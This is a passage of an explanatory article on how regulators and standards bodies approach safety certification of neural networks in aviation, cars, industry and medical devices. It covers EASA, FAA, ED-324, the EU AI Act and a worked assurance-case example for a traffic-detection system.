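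The first ballot brought about 1,800 comments, and the committee missed its planned publication date of June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with 31 December 2026 as the target. The supporting information and worked use cases are due in mid-2027, so even if the standard appears on time, its first users will have to interpret it without them.

### EASA's proposed rules

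In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07. EASA wrote them in response to the EU AI Act's provisions on high-risk systems and expects them to maintain the current level of safety. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems at two of EASA's AI levels. At level 1 the AI assists a person, at level 2 it makes decisions or acts under human oversight, and at level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention (EASA, 2026).

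These levels describe the human's role but not how bad a failure would be, so a developer needs both an AI level and a software level. EASA also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The person needs training, alerts and a realistic way to override the system. This is consistent with the trouble drivers have taking over from an automated car.

Unlike ED-324, the proposal includes unsupervised learning, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). Comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular fields, such as air traffic management.

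EASA's technical guidance has meanwhile moved ahead of its rules. On 3 June 2026 the agency released a third issue of the concept paper for comment, extending it to level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trial and error from rewards, so there is no set of labelled examples to trace.

### The FAA's approach

The FAA starts from individual projects. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, first released in August 2024, the agency plans to use existing rules where it can and to begin with functions of low criticality. It will approve learned AI, whose weights are fixed, before learning AI, which keeps changing in service. The FAA also warns against personifying AI and places responsibility for meeting the requirements on the designer and developer, "not the AI itself", as quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics'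 *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*.

Where existing rules do not fit, the FAA and the applicant use a document called an issue paper to agree on how the applicant will show compliance. The agreement covers one project, so other developers can learn only from the parts of it that become known.

American aviation bodies disagree on how much certification has to change for AI. In a policy statement, the Aerospace Industries Association, which represents manufacturers, says current certification is largely suitable for learned AI. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning rules out relying on traditional design assurance for such systems. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year FAA project, recommends new standards and certification processes for AI.

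### Has anyone certified an airborne neural network?

The clearest approval so far is for a method of showing compliance. Collins Aerospace developed a small level D network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The company gave the FAA a description of the network and its operational design domain, the training data and process, and test results. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom (Cofer) works at Collins, report that the FAA approved an issue paper accepting this kind of evidence. That approval establishes what the applicant has to show, but doesn't certify that the applicant has shown it.

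This was an easy case because the network replaces a slower conventional algorithm. Developers can use that algorithm to calculate the right answer for any input and compare the network's output with it, much as they can with a Safety Net. The pilot can also ignore a poor recommendation.

Daedalean's traffic detection is harder, because nobody can write down the correct output for every image of the sky. According to its roadmap, the company applied for certification in December 2021 and aimed for level C in 2023. It also planned to reach level B in 2024 for an emergency landing system. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* gave early 2025 as the expected date for traffic detection. By June 2025, the FAA and EASA had completed two of four audits, and AIN's *Situational Intelligence* (2025) put certification at the end of that year. EASA's AI programme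 manager later mentioned early 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*.

In January 2026 the defence company Destinus bought Daedalean. In its press release, Destinus (2026) calls Daedalean's technology "certified" but names no certificate, function or level. A system that warns pilots of a runway overrun may be certified first, as Dubois expected in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*. As of October 2026, neither the regulators nor the companies appear to have announced a certificate for either function.

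### Cars, factories and medical devices

The three main documents for carmakers are ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600. Industrial safety engineers have a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, and the ISO/IEC TS 22440 work that builds on it. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts plans for future changes to a network.

| Field | What replaces the code trace | What developers measure | Prescribed number |
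|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Record from data to installed network | Performance on independent data, robustness | Only for the failure condition of the aircraft |
| Cars, ISO 21448 | Analysis of driving scenarios | How often hazardous behaviour occurs, in known and unknown scenarios | None; the developer sets a criterion |
| Cars, ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety requirements for the AI system and its datasets | Properties derived from those requirements | None |
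| Cars, UL 4600 | Safety case for the whole vehicle | Indicators that test the case in service | None |
| Industry, ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Desired properties, with methods to achieve each | Whether the network has these properties | Only the SIL target for the safety function |
| Medical devices, FDA | Clinical evidence and an approved change plan | Accuracy on patients, before and after each change | None that applies to all devices |

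Carmakers needed ISO 21448 (2022) because ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, and a detector can miss a man bending over a pram without malfunctioning. The newer standard covers hazards that arise because a working system is not good enough, or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways. Developers look for triggering conditions, such as a low sun, that turn a weakness into a hazard. They then redesign the system or restrict its use, and test it in enough other scenarios to argue that unknown hazards are rare. How much testing is enough depends on the acceptance criterion, which developers choose themselves and have to justify.

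ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies this thinking to AI and includes a safety analysis of the dataset. UL 4600 adds indicators that show, during operation, when an assumption in the safety case is false. Waymo, for example, could have tracked the number of stopped school buses its cars pass, with a limit of zero.

The EU's 2022 regulation on type approval of fully automated vehicles, 2022/1426, gives an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. Demonstrating this rate by the zero-failure rule takes 30 million hours without a death, more than twice Waymo's total driving time up to June 2026.

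Industrial standards have been the most restrictive. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists artificial intelligence for fault correction as not recommended from SIL 2 upwards. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) is more permissive and sorts AI into three classes. Existing standards are enough for the first class. Engineers have to find additional methods to show the required properties for the second, and nobody knows of sufficient methods for the third. A pedestrian detector would belong in the second class at best. The ISO/IEC TS 22440 work is meant to turn TR 5469 into requirements, with guidance and examples. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), on the website of Britain's nuclear regulator, lists data-driven and unexpected behaviour among the challenges for assurance.

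Medical regulators have far more experience than aviation regulators with approving neural networks, and they accept much higher error rates. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease in photographs without a doctor interpreting them. In its trial, the system detected about 87% of cases, against a target of more than 85%, and correctly cleared about 90% of healthy patients, against a target of more than 82.5%. A 13% miss rate would be unacceptable for an aircraft function, but many diabetic patients would otherwise get no eye examination.

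Each retrained network needs new tests, and normally a new review if the update could significantly affect safety. The other fields have mostly avoided this problem, but the FDA addresses it with predetermined change control plans. In such a plan, the manufacturer describes the intended changes, how it will retrain and test the network, and the risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release updates without a new submission if they follow the plan and meet its criteria. Much then depends on the test data, which become less informative if the manufacturer reuses them for every update.

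### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their life, so that people can identify risks and monitor the systems' operation. Providers and users must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Providers must also achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and declare it, with the metrics, in the instructions for use. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the Act mentions redundancy, backups and fail-safe plans as possible measures.

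The Act sets no minimum accuracy or maximum failure rate. Its logging duty does not guarantee that an investigator can explain an error. If a detector misses a pedestrian, a log of its detections has no entry for her. Only stored images would reveal the miss, and the Act does not require every system to store its inputs.

These duties do not apply directly to aircraft or cars, which have their own EU safety laws. For aviation, Article 108 of the Act amends the basic regulation so that future AI rules take the duties into account. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's first attempt at such rules. Some developers are still finding out whether their system counts as high-risk. The European Commission took comments on draft guidance for classifying systems until 23 June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU publishes draft guidance on high-risk AI classification under AI Act* (2026).

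The duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July of that year postponed them, The National Law Review reported. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as safety components of critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

### One claim in an assurance case

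An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It breaks a broad claim into smaller ones that evidence can support directly. UL 4600 is built around such a case, and Jin and Kapusta (2025) propose a claims-based framework for the US Department of Defense.

Aerospace Testing International reports that PilotEye, the fixed-wing version of Daedalean's traffic detection, can detect a Cessna 172 at two miles (3.2 km). A hypothetical claim for a similar system might be: "In daylight and clear air, the system warns the pilot of at least 95% of light aircraft on a collision course by the time they are 3.2 km away, which is early enough to avoid them."

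| Smaller claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 km is early enough | Two aircraft closing at 240 knots need 26 seconds to meet, and the pilot is assumed to need 15 | A slower reaction or a faster aircraft |
| The network detects at least 95% at that distance | It detected the other aircraft in all 59 test encounters | Real encounters are harder than the tests |
| The installed network behaves like the tested one | Both give identical outputs on recorded images | An update after the comparison |
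| The pilot acts on the warning | Trials in a simulator | Frequent false alarms teach pilots to ignore it |

The second claim is the weakest link. Fifty-nine successes do support a detection rate above 95% with 95% confidence, but only for encounters like those in the test. Suppose the test pilots always approached against a clear sky, where the network detects 99% of aircraft. In service, one encounter in five is against hills or a low sun, where it detects 60%. The true rate is then

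0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 60% = 91.2%,

so the claim is false. Yet the network still has a 55% chance of passing all 59 tests, and every number in the evidence would be accurate.

More flights against a clear sky would not help. The developers could choose test encounters from records of real near misses, or they could limit the claim to encounters against the sky, which would make the system less useful. An assurance case helps a reviewer find the assumption on which the claim depends, if the case includes that assumption, but it does not show which option is better.

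### Process, proof or service record

People who accept that networks can't have a code trace still disagree about which evidence should matter most. EASA and ED-324 rely mainly on process. One argument for this is that regulators have never had a failure rate for conventional software either, and aircraft with such software have a good record.

But that record comes from a process in which people could read the requirements and compare them with the code. Learning assurance has no comparable record, and in Cheng and colleagues' motorway experiment, checking the training data did not make the networks equally safe. Defenders of process can reply that learning assurance includes tests of the finished network as well as its history, and that regulators have kept networks away from levels A and B for this reason. This reply is sound for a warning system, but it does not show how to approve networks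 for functions whose failure kills people, where the missing trace matters most.

Proof could in principle provide such a route, since it also covers inputs that nobody thought to test. For perception, however, it covers only tiny neighbourhoods around known images. A draft by ISO/IEC on verifying AI systems, DTS 42119-3, treats formal methods and other analysis as a complement to testing. Engineers can verify the switching logic and backup of a simplex design instead of the network, but this works only where the logic has a trustworthy measurement of the danger, as in Auto GCAS.

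Others would judge a network by its behaviour. Ford, an industry representative, says in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, "We verify each feature by its behavior and its effect on system safety". Ford's reason is that pilots do not care whether a function uses a neural network. Waymo's 271 million miles show how persuasive a large amount of behavioural evidence can be.

New systems never have enough operating hours to show that they meet the allowed failure rate. Avidyne, the avionics company that developed PilotEye with Daedalean, has flight-tested it for hundreds of hours. Five hundred hours without a failure would support a failure rate of 6 × 10⁻³ per hour, which is 600 times the rate allowed for a major failure condition. Collecting the missing hours in service would expose people to an unmeasured risk.

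The FAA's approach is to collect operating hours first where errors do little harm, in advisory functions, drones and cargo flights, and then move on to more critical uses. This is sensible, but a good record in one use does not automatically carry over to the next. When a network only advises, the pilot may reject a bad recommendation without reporting it, so the error is never counted. A million such hours would show that the pilots and the network are safe together. Before the network could act alone, its developers would have to review the recorded inputs and count the errors that the pilots had caught.
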